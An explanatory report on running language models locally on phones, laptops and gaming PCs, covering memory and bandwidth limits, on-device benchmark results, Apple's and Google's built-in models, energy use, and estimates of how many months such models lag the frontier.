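# Running capable AI models on phones and personal computers: what fits, how far it lags the frontier, and what limits capability per byte

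## What a phone or computer needs to run a language model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly run in data centers. It is unclear whether phones, laptops and gaming PCs can run models as good as the best ones from a year earlier. The underlying question is how much ability can fit into each byte of a model, and what sets that limit.

A model can run on someone's own device only if its developer has published its parameters, the learned numbers that make it up. Such models are called open-weight. Frontier models, the most capable ones publicly available at a given date, are mostly closed, and people use them over the internet. Comparisons therefore usually set a small open-weight model of today against a much larger closed model from some time ago. The lag is the time from when a frontier model reaches a given score to when a model that fits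 on the device matches it.

### Parameters, bits and tokens

Parameters are also called weights, and "27B" in a model's name means it has 27 billion of them. The model works on text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, adding each to the text and then running the whole calculation again to produce the next.

Developers commonly release models with each parameter stored as a 16-bit number. Quantization stores the parameters in fewer bits, such as 4 bits each, which shrinks the model roughly in proportion and reduces accuracy somewhat.

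The software keeps intermediate results for every token so far, a "key" and a "value" at each layer of the model, so that it doesn't have to repeat work on the earlier text. This working memory is called the KV cache. It starts small and grows with the length of the conversation.

A dense model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of parameters, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. For example, the research group Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B at 31 billion parameters, of which roughly 3 billion (the "A3B" in its name) are active for any one token. The device still has to store all 31 billion, since the next token may need different blocks.

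### How much memory a model takes

With $N$ parameters at $b$ bits each, and eight bits to the byte, the sum is

$$\text{memory needed} = \frac{N \times b}{8} + \text{KV cache} + \text{overhead}$$

For a 27B model at 16 bits per weight, the first term is 27 billion × 16 / 8 bytes, or 54 GB. At exactly 4 bits it would be 13.5 GB, but real 4-bit files are larger. Low-bit formats also store a shared scale factor for each small group of weights. One 16-bit factor for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the file to about 15 GB. Many builds also keep the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) puts a good 4-bit build at 18 GB, or about 5.3 bits per weight. The company's own version of the model, at 1.125 bits per weight, takes 3.9 GB.

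The KV cache depends on the model's design as well as on the length of the text. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives the arithmetic:

$$\text{cache in bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{tokens} \times 2$$

The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. KV heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers and 4 KV heads of size 128, so each token takes up about 57 kilobytes and a text of 8,192 tokens takes up 0.47 GB. Mistral-7B is a slightly smaller file, but it has 32 layers and 8 KV heads, so it needs 1.07 GB for the same text.

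Overhead is the other memory the software uses while it runs, such as buffers for the calculation in progress, and it varies a lot between programs. The blog post *LLM throughput upper bounds* gives the example of a dense 32B model with 18 GB of weights at 4 bits, 6 GB of overhead and 0.26 GB of cache per thousand tokens. A conversation of 8,000 tokens then needs about 26 GB in total. At 70,000 tokens the cache is as big as the weights, so a model that fits on a device for a short chat may not fit for a long document.

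### Why a 12 GB iPhone leaves a model about 6 GB

Whether a device can run a model depends on its memory budget, the memory left for the model after the operating system and other apps are accounted for. On phones, this is much less than the advertised memory. PrismML puts it at about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone, and the KV cache has to fit in that along with the model's weights.

This is partly because iOS shuts down apps that exceed a memory limit. Developers can request a higher limit, but Apple grants it only on some models. One developer measured the limit and posted the results on Apple's forum as *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB*. An app could use about 6,144 MB on an iPhone 16 Pro Max with 8 GB of memory, and the same amount on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with 12 GB, even with the higher limit switched on. The developer was trying to run a version of Google's Gemma 4 that took up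 4.4 GB once loaded, and had to shrink a buffer from 512 MB to 64 MB before a test with images, video and audio would finish.

A second forum post, *Metal recommendedMaxWorkingSetSize vs actual RAM on iPhone (LLM load fails)*, reports that a 7.32 GB model failed to load on a 12 GB iPhone, while models of 7 and 8 billion parameters ran. The 6 GB cap seems to explain this better than the 8 GB guideline in Apple's graphics software that the poster suspected, since the model that failed was smaller than 8 GB.

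Two developers' posts are weak evidence, though they agree with PrismML's figure. Apple could change a cap of this kind in a software update, and its own models may not face the same cap. TechRepublic's *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing* reports that the company's strongest on-device model requires a phone with 12 GB of memory. Apple has not explained whether the model needs that much or whether the requirement includes a safety margin.

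### Why memory speed limits text speed

Fitting the model is only half of it. To produce one token, the processor must fetch every active parameter from memory, plus the KV cache, and then fetch them all again for the next token. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory can deliver those bytes, so

$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

On a device with 100 GB/s of bandwidth, a dense model that takes up 15 GB (the 27B model above at about 4.5 bits) can generate at most 100 / 15, or about 7, tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model with 31B total parameters and 3B active needs slightly more memory at the same 4.5 bits, about 17 GB, but it reads only about 1.7 GB per token, so its limit is nearly 60 tokens a second. Reading the cache lowers both limits somewhat.

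A faster processor doesn't help because the arithmetic units already spend most of their time waiting for data, as Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *RooflineBench*. Each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token and occupies two bytes at 16 bits, so the processor performs roughly one operation for each byte it fetches. At 4 bits, it performs about four. The five devices whose limits they plot, which range from a Raspberry Pi 5 to an RTX 3090 graphics card, could perform between 9 and 38 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte.

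Data centers get around this limit by serving many people at once, so that one pass over the weights produces a token for each of them. *DecDEC* (2024), a paper on quantization, points out that a personal device cannot do this because it usually has one user. Speculative decoding partly gets around the limit for a single user. A method that needs little computation drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass over its weights, which can yield more than one token. Arithmetic speed is normally the limit when the model reads a prompt, because the processor can handle all the prompt's tokens in parallel.

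The rule gives a ceiling, and real devices fall short of it by varying amounts. Chen measured this with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at 16 bits on four NVIDIA cards, one user at a time. On the L4, a data-center card whose memory bandwidth of 300 GB/s is close to that of a good laptop, Qwen-2.5-7B (15.2 GB of weights) took 62 milliseconds per token with a short text, or 16 tokens a second, which is 81% of the ceiling. The H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, reached only 27% of its ceiling. Chen attributes the gap to the time spent launching the many small operations behind each token, which does not shrink when memory gets faster. Recording the sequence of operations once and replaying it sped up the H100 by 26% and the L4 by only 3%, which supports this explanation. But the H100 still ran at well under half its ceiling, so launch time can't explain the whole gap.

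Chen also found that long texts slow a model down. Mistral-7B on the L4 fell from 74% of the ceiling at 2,048 tokens to 35% at 16,384, even after accounting for the larger cache. Chen's results also show that quantization speeds up a model only if the software handles the smaller numbers well. Going from 16 bits to 4 should have cut the L4's 62 milliseconds to about a quarter, but one common program took 59, another took 45, and the fastest took 17.

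### What current devices offer

The memory and bandwidth figures below come mainly from Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* and *MacBook Air (13-inch, M5)* and NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*. Apple does not advertise how much memory its phones have, so those sizes come from MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026), which took them from Apple's software for developers. The bandwidth of a leading Android phone chip comes from Notebookcheck's *Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5*, and the graphics card's bandwidth from HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*. The phone budgets are based on the 6 GB measurements above. The computer budgets are rough estimates that leave a quarter of a laptop's memory, or a couple of gigabytes of a graphics card's, for everything other than the model. The last column applies the bandwidth rule to a dense model that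 fills the budget.

| Device class | Example | Memory | Budget for a model | Bandwidth | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range phone | iPhone 17 | 8 GB | 6 GB at most | no published figure | unknown |
| Top phone | iPhone 18 Pro for memory, Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 for bandwidth | 12 GB | about 6 GB | up to 84.8 GB/s | 14 |
| Ordinary laptop | MacBook Air, M5 | 16 GB | about 12 GB | 153 GB/s | 13 |
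| High-memory laptop | MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 GB | about 96 GB | 614 GB/s | 6 |
| Gaming PC | GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB, on the card | about 30 GB | about 1,800 GB/s | 60 |

The iPhone 17 represents the middle of the phone market here, though it is better than a typical phone in that range. The RTX 5090 is the top gaming card. PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* lists 16 GB for the RTX 5080 and 12 GB for the RTX 5070, so many gaming PCs have far less memory than the last row suggests. The iPhone 18 Pro has no more memory than the 17 Pro, in a year when a chip shortage has pushed up prices. Apple advertises 50 percent higher memory bandwidth for the new phone but doesn't give a figure in GB/s.

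With a gigabyte set aside for the cache and overhead, a phone's 6 GB holds a model of about 9B parameters at 4.5 bits per weight. The gaming card holds a 27B model with room for a long conversation. The 128 GB laptop could hold a model of roughly 160B, but a dense model of that size would generate at most six tokens a second, which is why mixture-of-experts models suit such machines so well. Speed matters more than it used to because many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. At 14 tokens a second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take about six minutes.

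### Recall and reasoning

How good a model that fits on a device is depends on what the user wants from it, particularly whether they need factual recall or reasoning skill. Factual recall means answering from facts stored in the weights, without search or documents, such as the year of a minor treaty or the director of an obscure film. Reasoning skill means working things out, following instructions, writing code or using tools. One method of long division works for every pair of numbers, whereas knowing the date of one treaty does not help with the date of another, so there is some reason to expect that facts take up space in a way that skills do not. A search tool can supply a missing fact, but the model still needs the skill to make sense of what the search finds. Some tests measure the two abilities separately. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, an independent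 testing firm's set of five tests for phone-sized models, measures knowledge in one test and tool use, instruction following and mathematics in others. The separation is never perfect, and the set's hard science questions require both facts and reasoning. The firm's headline score averages all five tests, so two models with the same score can have quite different strengths.

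## Tests of models running on actual phones and computers

### Small models on an iPhone 17 Pro

Artificial Analysis launched its phone tests in August 2026 with Liquid AI, a company that makes small models and the software for timing them. At launch, *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) gave scores for 41 builds, 33 of which ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. The other phone in the benchmark is Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra. Both phones have 12 GB of memory.

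A model qualifies if it fits in 8 GB, including a KV cache for 8,000 tokens. Every build has 4-bit weights or smaller and runs in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program. The average score gives equal weight to five tests, whose rules are in Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*:

| Test | What the model has to do | Size | A leading score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
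| BFCL | Call the right software tool, or decline if none fits | 640 tasks | 77%, Qwen3.5 9B |
| IFBench | Follow exact instructions, such as a word count | 294 prompts | 59%, LFM2.5-2.6B |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts on 42 topics, or admit to not knowing | 6,000 questions | 15% correct, Ornith-1.0-9B |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions with four options | 198 questions | 79%, Qwen3.5 9B |
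| MATH-500 | Solve high-school competition problems | 500 problems | 96%, Nanbeige4.2-3B |

The question and answer together must fit in 16,000 tokens (16K), and an answer cut off at that limit counts as wrong. Artificial Analysis gives each build one set of scores for all devices, while Liquid AI measures speed and memory on the phones. The table below shows the leading models on the iPhone. Times cover reading a 1,024-token prompt and writing a 256-token reply, and a dash marks a figure missing from the launch article.

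| Model | Score, 16K limit | Score, 64K limit | Score, one-minute limit | Seconds for a short reply | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 64 | 38 | 8.0 | 2.3 GB |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 65 | 18 | 21.4 | 4.0 GB |
| Ornith-1.0-9B | 62 | – | – | over 25 | 6.9 GB |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 61 | 64 | 14 | over 25 | 6.9 GB |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 59 | 66 | – | 5.7 | – |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | – | 47 | 5.7 | – |

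Two models of about 3B parameters matched or beat models three times their size, partly because of the token limit. Qwen3.5 9B hit the limit on 29% of its answers and wrote 74.5 million tokens over the whole benchmark. Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored within two points of it with 5.2 million. Raising the limit to 64K raises Qwen3.5 9B's score by three points, but a cache that long doesn't fit in a phone's memory, and at 55 tokens a second a full 64K answer would take about twenty minutes.

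If each answer must be finished within a minute, the ranking changes almost completely. Nanbeige4.2-3B generates 14 tokens a second on the iPhone, so it has about 850 tokens per answer and rarely finishes reasoning. LFM2.5-8B-A1B comes first with a score of 47. It is fast because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1.5B of its 8.5B parameters for each token. Few people would wait much longer than a minute for a phone to reply, so the best phone models are noticeably weaker in ordinary use than you would expect from their headline scores.

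### What the phone scores leave out

The models did much worse on knowledge than on the other tests. The leading models solved over 90% of the competition math problems, but the best at recalling facts answered only 15% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. Most of them also guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis found that, on the questions each model failed to answer correctly, LFM2.5-2.6B refrained from giving a wrong answer 79% of the time, Nanbeige4.2-3B 33%, and the two versions of Qwen3.5 9B 24% and 1%.

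This measure makes up a tenth of the overall score, so the 46-point difference between LFM2.5-2.6B and Nanbeige4.2-3B adds 4.6 points to the gap between their overall scores. Without the knowledge test, LFM2.5-2.6B would fall behind Nanbeige4.2-3B and both 9B models. It is reasonable to reward a small model for declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge, since it can then look the answer up, but this means a high score here doesn't indicate broad knowledge. Liquid AI also makes LFM2.5-2.6B, which is a conflict of interest, though Artificial Analysis ran the quality tests itself and checked Liquid AI's timing method.

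Two models peaked at 6.9 GB of memory and still ran, which is hard to reconcile with the 6 GB limit that a developer measured on a 12 GB iPhone. This is possibly because llama.cpp can map the weights file into memory instead of copying it, and iOS may not count all of the mapped pages toward the app's limit. Either way, 6.9 GB leaves little memory for anything else on the phone.

Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette* reports that LFM2.5-8B-A1B generated text 2.4 times as fast as the dense Qwen3.5-4B on the Galaxy S26 Ultra with a 2,048-token prompt. It still took up 5.7 GB, because the phone has to store the inactive parameters too. Long prompts slowed some models far more than others. When the prompt grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, IBM's Granite-4.0-H-350M kept 78% of its speed, while Granite-4.0-350M, a model of the same size with a different design, kept 34%.

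Liquid AI advises against using the results to compare the two phones. It ran the models on the iPhone's graphics processor but on the Samsung's main processor, because no Android graphics option was consistently faster across all the models. It left out the phones' dedicated AI processors, which did not yet support enough of the models. Better software could therefore make both phones faster, especially the Samsung.

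### The models that Apple and Google build into phones

Most people who run a model on their phone use the one that comes with the operating system. In June 2026, Apple described its two current models, AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced. AFM 3 Core is a dense model with 3B parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20B parameters and uses 1B to 4B at a time, depending on the task. The Advanced model powers more expressive voices and more accurate dictation, both of which use only 1B. Apple developed the models with Google, and *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes them as distilled from Google's Gemini models, meaning that Apple trained them on the larger models' outputs.

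Apple's overview doesn't give the number of bits per weight for the new models. Apple's 2025 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, gives 2 bits for the previous 3B model, which was trained with the rounding already applied so that it could adapt to it. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* adds that the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers, used 4 bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, disputes that the scheme was a uniform 2 bits. The 4-bit embedding layer may partly explain the disagreement, and Apple's own report is the better authority on the rest.

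At 2 bits per weight, a 20B-parameter model would take up 5 GB, nearly all of a phone's memory budget. Apple avoids this by keeping the whole model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps. For each prompt, a small part of the model selects a set of experts, and the phone copies those into memory next to the parameters that every prompt uses. The result behaves like a dense model of up to 4B parameters. A standard mixture-of-experts model can switch experts at every token, but flash is too slow for that, so Apple's model uses one set for the whole prompt and changes it only occasionally while generating the response.

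Most iPhones lack the 12 GB of memory that the design's larger model requires, as TechSpot reports in *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM*. The design also uses more storage, as Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* when iOS 27 came out in September. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) observed the model from the outside on a Mac, tracing its disk reads, memory use and power use, and concluded that the design saves both memory and battery.

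There is little evidence on how good these models are. Apple mostly compares them with its own earlier ones. Its graders preferred AFM 3 Core's text on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%, and the rest were presumably ties. They preferred the new dictation to the old by 44.7% to 17.6%. Neither result shows how the models compare with the open-weight ones in the phone benchmark.

Apple sends harder work to the cloud. A server model on Apple's own chips handles much of it, and another makes and edits images. The most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers. Apple uses it for complex reasoning and for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps.

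Google's built-in phone model, Gemini Nano, has grown slowly. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC*, the first version had 1.8B parameters, the second had 3.25B, and the third and fourth have roughly 4B. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives a similar limit, about 4B at 4 bits, for the flagship phones of Google, Samsung and Motorola in 2026. The phone benchmark shows that a 12 GB phone can run a 9B model, but a built-in model has to share memory with other running apps, which probably explains why phone makers choose smaller ones.

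### A million questions for local models

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of models for personal computers. A team from Stanford University and Together AI gave about a million queries to more than 20 local models on eight kinds of processor. Half of the queries were messages people had sent to ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest came from a collection of reasoning questions, mostly in science and math, and about 38,000 came from two multiple-choice exams.

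Local models successfully answered 88.7% of the queries, if a query counts as answered when any one of the 20-odd models got it right. The best single model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3%. To get 88.7% in practice, a user would need all of the models on the computer and a perfect way of choosing between them for each question. With only four models, none larger than 20B, the figure was 80.7%.

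Counting the best of many attempts also rewards luck. One of the exams has ten options per question, and if 20 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$). Luck explains much less of the models' result, because they do far better than guessing and often make the same mistakes. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that it is part of the reason the pool of local models beat the best of three frontier models on the reasoning questions and both exams. The 71.3% figure is a better guide to what one person would get.

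The criterion for success depended on the type of query. For the reasoning questions, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, compared each answer with a reference answer. For the exams, the team checked which option the model had picked. The ChatGPT messages usually have no single right answer, so GPT-4o compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as a success. This comparison is a weak test of the strongest models. GPT-OSS-120B passed it on 89.2% of messages and GPT-5, a frontier model of the time, on only 81.9%, which probably reflects GPT-4o's preferences more than which model was better.

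The success rate rose quickly over two years. The team took the best local model and a strong local processor for each year:

| Year | Model | Processor | Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B, 47B | Quadro RTX 6000 | 24 GB | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | RTX 6000 Ada | 48 GB | 48.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 128 GB | 71.3% |

The last step comes partly from using a bigger computer. The study counts a model as local if it has at most 20B active parameters, regardless of its total, and GPT-OSS-120B needs a machine with around 128 GB of memory. Most of the gain is still available on smaller machines. GPT-OSS-20B, which takes about 11 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, averaged 66.7% across the four sets of queries, and Qwen3-8B scored 57.5%, nine points more than a model of the same size a year earlier.

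All of these queries are single-turn: the model reads one message and writes one reply. They favor small models for several reasons. The messages are at most 32,000 characters, so the models never have to keep track of a long document or project. The models also never have to build on their own earlier mistakes. And nearly half of the ChatGPT messages are about arts, entertainment and media, where many different replies are acceptable. The pool of local models handled over 93% of queries in creative fields but 60% in architecture and engineering.

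### Are local chips less efficient?

The study is named after its main measure, accuracy divided by the power the processor draws. By this measure, the best local setup improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. But when both ran the same models one query at a time, NVIDIA's B200 data-center chip scored 1.4 times as high as Apple's M4 Max. Its accuracy per joule, which also accounts for how long each answer takes, was 1.6 to 2.3 times as high. For SambaNova's SN40L, another data-center chip, accuracy per joule was up to 7.4 times as high as the M4 Max's.

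The 1.4 may be wrong, because the power figures behind it are inconsistent. Dividing a model's accuracy by its accuracy per watt gives about 350 W for the M4 Max and 250 W for the B200, for all four Qwen3 models tested. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues give 145 W for the lowest-powered machine in their main tests, which must be the Mac, judging by their hardware list. A table in the appendix shows the same chip drawing 240 W. The Mac would roughly match the B200's accuracy per watt at 240 W and be 1.7 times better at 145 W.

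A stronger reason to think that data centers use less energy per answer is that they serve many people at once. When the B200 processed 64 queries together, its accuracy per joule rose 11- to 20-fold. Sending easy queries to a local model can still save energy, mainly because the local model is much smaller than the one in the cloud. In the team's simulation, a router that chose correctly between local and cloud for 80% of queries used 64% less energy than sending every query to Qwen3-235B, even when the cloud chip handled 16 queries at a time.

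### Models of about 30B for PCs

Developers now release models sized for a good laptop or a gaming PC. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30B parameters. Oberoi reports that it would normally need over 55 GB of memory but takes under 20 GB at 4 bits. Meta built it for agent work such as writing and debugging code, using tools, and retrying after an error. It comes with a small drafting model for speculative decoding.

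At 4.5 bits per weight, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B takes roughly 15 GB and Google's Gemma 4 31B roughly 17 GB, not counting the cache. The bandwidth rule limits them to 100 to 120 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 and 35 to 40 on an M5 Max laptop. The 12 and 16 GB cards in many gaming PCs can't hold either model plus a useful cache. Neither model fits on a phone unless a developer shrinks it to 1 or 2 bits per weight, as PrismML did with Bonsai 27B.

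There are fewer independent tests of this class on actual computers than on phones. Artificial Analysis plans a benchmark of laptops and workstations for late 2026. Liquid AI has timed smaller models on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max, and its results show that size and speed alone are a poor basis for choosing a model. Granite-4.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B generated text at almost the same speed and used almost the same amount of memory, but Granite scored 7.3 points higher on following instructions and Ministral scored 14 points higher on the science questions.

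### Keeping part of a model in slower memory

A model that is too big for the fastest memory can keep some of its weights in a slower kind. On a gaming PC, that means the computer's main memory or its solid-state drive (SSD). The time per token is then the sum of the reading times for each:

$$\text{time per token} \geq \frac{\text{bytes read from the card}}{\text{card bandwidth}} + \frac{\text{bytes read from main memory}}{\text{its bandwidth}} + \frac{\text{bytes read from the SSD}}{\text{its bandwidth}}$$

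A mixture-of-experts model with 10B active parameters at 4.5 bits reads about 5.6 GB per token. Reading all of it from an RTX 5090's memory, at about 1,800 GB/s, would allow at most 320 tokens a second. The limit would be 16 from a typical desktop's main memory (about 90 GB/s) and about one from a fast SSD (about 7 GB/s). Slow reads take up most of the total time, so if just a tenth of the bytes came from the SSD and the rest from the card, the limit would drop from 320 to 12.

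Software can overlap some of the reading, but keeping such a model fast requires reading very little from slower memory and storage. Mixture-of-experts models allow this because they use some experts much more often than others. Edge0-145B, an open-weight model with 145B parameters, about 10B of them active, keeps its frequently used experts in the graphics processor's memory and a library of about 40 GB in main memory (Edge0, 2026). Another 48 GB, which Edge0 calls vocabulary data, stays on the SSD. If this is a lookup table, as the name suggests, each token needs only a few rows of it, so the drive's slowness would matter little. Each group of 64 experts also shares two large matrices, and each expert stores only its differences.

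Edge0 reports more than 80 tokens a second on a laptop, with a peak memory use of 29 GB. At 80 tokens a second, reading 5.6 GB for each token would take 450 GB/s. That is within the 614 GB/s of a top MacBook Pro but far beyond an ordinary laptop, though speculative decoding would lower the requirement. The memory figure is harder to accept, because a 40 GB library in main memory doesn't fit in 29 GB. On a Mac the graphics processor shares the same memory, so the 29 GB presumably leaves something out. The reported figures come from the company's own tests, but it has released the weights and software, so others can check them.

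Edge0 also says that a 35B model runs at over 37 tokens a second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max with about 2.5 GB of memory. At 4.5 bits the whole model would take about 20 GB, so most of it must stay in storage, as with Apple's 20B model. Apple chose to switch experts only occasionally because flash storage is slow, so Edge0's speed would be impressive if others can reproduce it.

### Heat and battery life

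The phone speeds above were measured on phones that weren't overheating. Liquid AI checks the phone's temperature and workload before each timed run and publishes only the runs that pass these checks. This makes the results repeatable, but they don't show how much a phone slows down when someone uses a model for half an hour.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured power on an iPhone 16 Pro, an older phone with 8 GB of memory. Qwen3-4B at 4 bits drew 9.5 W and took 37 seconds per question, or about 350 joules. A 14 watt-hour battery, typical for a phone that size, holds 50,000 joules, so around 140 such answers would drain it even with the screen off. An M4 Max answered in 3.5 seconds but used more than twice the energy per question. It was also more accurate, at 44.5% against 38%, which the team attributes to the phone's quantization format and its lack of memory for the cache.

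These phone figures are rough. The same table includes a run of Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, where the weights alone would fill the phone's 8 GB of memory, and the paper doesn't explain how that was possible. The speed and power figures at 4 bits are still plausible for such a phone.

Laptops have bigger batteries than phones but use much more power. Edge0 reports a typical draw of 120 W for its 145B model. At that rate, a 100 watt-hour battery, the largest that airlines normally allow in a laptop, would last 50 minutes. The company reports no throttling at that power in its own setup, but a laptop running a model this size needs to be plugged in for long jobs.

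### Multi-step tasks

Agent tasks are harder for small models than single questions because errors accumulate over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes only 36% of the time. Two models with similar accuracy on single questions can therefore differ widely on long tasks. Real agents catch some of their errors, though doing so also takes skill.

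Artificial Analysis left long agent tasks out of its phone benchmark because phone-sized models rarely finish any. These models score close to zero on tests such as Terminal-Bench, where a model has to complete jobs by typing commands into a computer. The phone benchmark's closest equivalent is 200 tasks that take several rounds of tool use, which make up only a third of one of its five tests.

Larger local models can finish some of these tasks. In a small follow-up to their main study, Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran models as agents on an M4 Max with 128 GB of memory. On 80 Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-OSS-120B completed 28% and MiniMax-M2.5, a newer open-weight model, completed 37.5%. On GAIA, which has 165 research-assistant questions that require tools, MiniMax-M2.5 got 14% and the smaller Qwen3-30B got 6%. The same models scored only about two points higher at full precision on a server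 with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, so the main limit on scores was the models' own ability, though the Mac took 10 to 15 times as long per task. The researchers call the experiment a sanity check, and with so few tasks, a two-point difference could be chance. But GPT-OSS-120B's drop from 71% on single questions to 28% on terminal tasks is too big to be chance, though the two sets of tasks differ in more than the number of steps.

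## Studies of how far consumer devices lag the frontier

The tests above show what a model on a phone or computer can do now, but not how far behind the frontier that is.

### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

Epoch AI measured the lag for gaming PCs in August 2025 and concluded that a single RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Both frontier models and the models that fit on such a GPU have improved a lot since then, so the lag may have changed.

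Epoch first worked out how large a model each card could hold. It assumed weights of 0.54 bytes per parameter, typical of 4-bit files, a KV cache of about 7.1 GB for 8,000 tokens (8K), and about 2.1 GB of overhead. For the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, that gives

$$\frac{24 - 7.1 - 2.1}{0.54} \approx 27 \text{ billion parameters}$$

The same calculation for the 32 GB RTX 5090 gives about 42 billion parameters. Epoch capped model size at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 era and 40 billion for the RTX 5090 era, so some of the progress it measured came from the newer card's larger memory.

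Epoch then took the top-scoring models under the cap and the top frontier models, fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time, and averaged the distance between the two lines in months:

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
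| LMArena | People's votes between two models' replies | 12.4 months |

The first three lags are not independent, because the index included the other two tests at the time. Comparisons of individual models show similar lags. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 became the first frontier model to pass that score.

The LMArena figure of 12.4 months overstates the lag in August 2025 because it is an average over the whole period, during which the lag was shrinking. Small models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80. Small models therefore took 0.8 years to gain 100 points, while frontier models took 1.25 years, so the lag shrank by more than five months for every 100 points. The July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B-A3B reached 1,382 points, a level that o1 had passed less than eight months before.

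### Why the real lag may have been longer

Reasoning models produce much longer outputs than the study's 8K-token limit allows. Epoch had found that their average output was growing fivefold a year and that some already averaged 20,000 tokens. Epoch estimated that the cache would then need about 16 GB, which would cut the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 from 40B parameters to about 25B, and on an RTX 4090 from 28B to about 11B. The leading small models of mid-2025 had 30B to 32B, so they would not have fit on either card.

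This probably overstates the memory problem, because Epoch's cache estimate is high for recent designs. A 32B model that uses 0.26 GB of cache per thousand tokens, like the example in the first section, needs about 5 GB for 20,000 tokens, which is less than Epoch set aside for 8,000. The delay is harder to avoid, since a 20,000-token answer takes over three minutes at the RTX 5090's ceiling of roughly 100 tokens a second for a model this size.

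Benchmark tuning is a bigger concern. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, which would make the lag on real tasks somewhat longer. The scores also come from leaderboards and developers, who normally test models at full precision, whereas the size caps are based on 4-bit weights. A user could, however, run a bigger model by keeping part of it in main memory or using fewer bits per weight. Epoch expects this to shorten the lag only modestly and to reduce speed or quality.

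### Open-weight models of any size

Most other studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, whether or not the open ones fit on a home computer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. It measured this on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. Mozilla also found a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

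The leading open-weight models are far too big for consumer devices. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June 2026, has 744B parameters (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). At 4.5 bits per weight it would take about 420 GB, more than three times the memory of a 128 GB laptop.

The four-month figure may also depend on which tests go into the index. *How far behind are open models* (Ihle and colleagues, 2026), a study on the forum LessWrong, used nine benchmarks with public test data and eight with private test data. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

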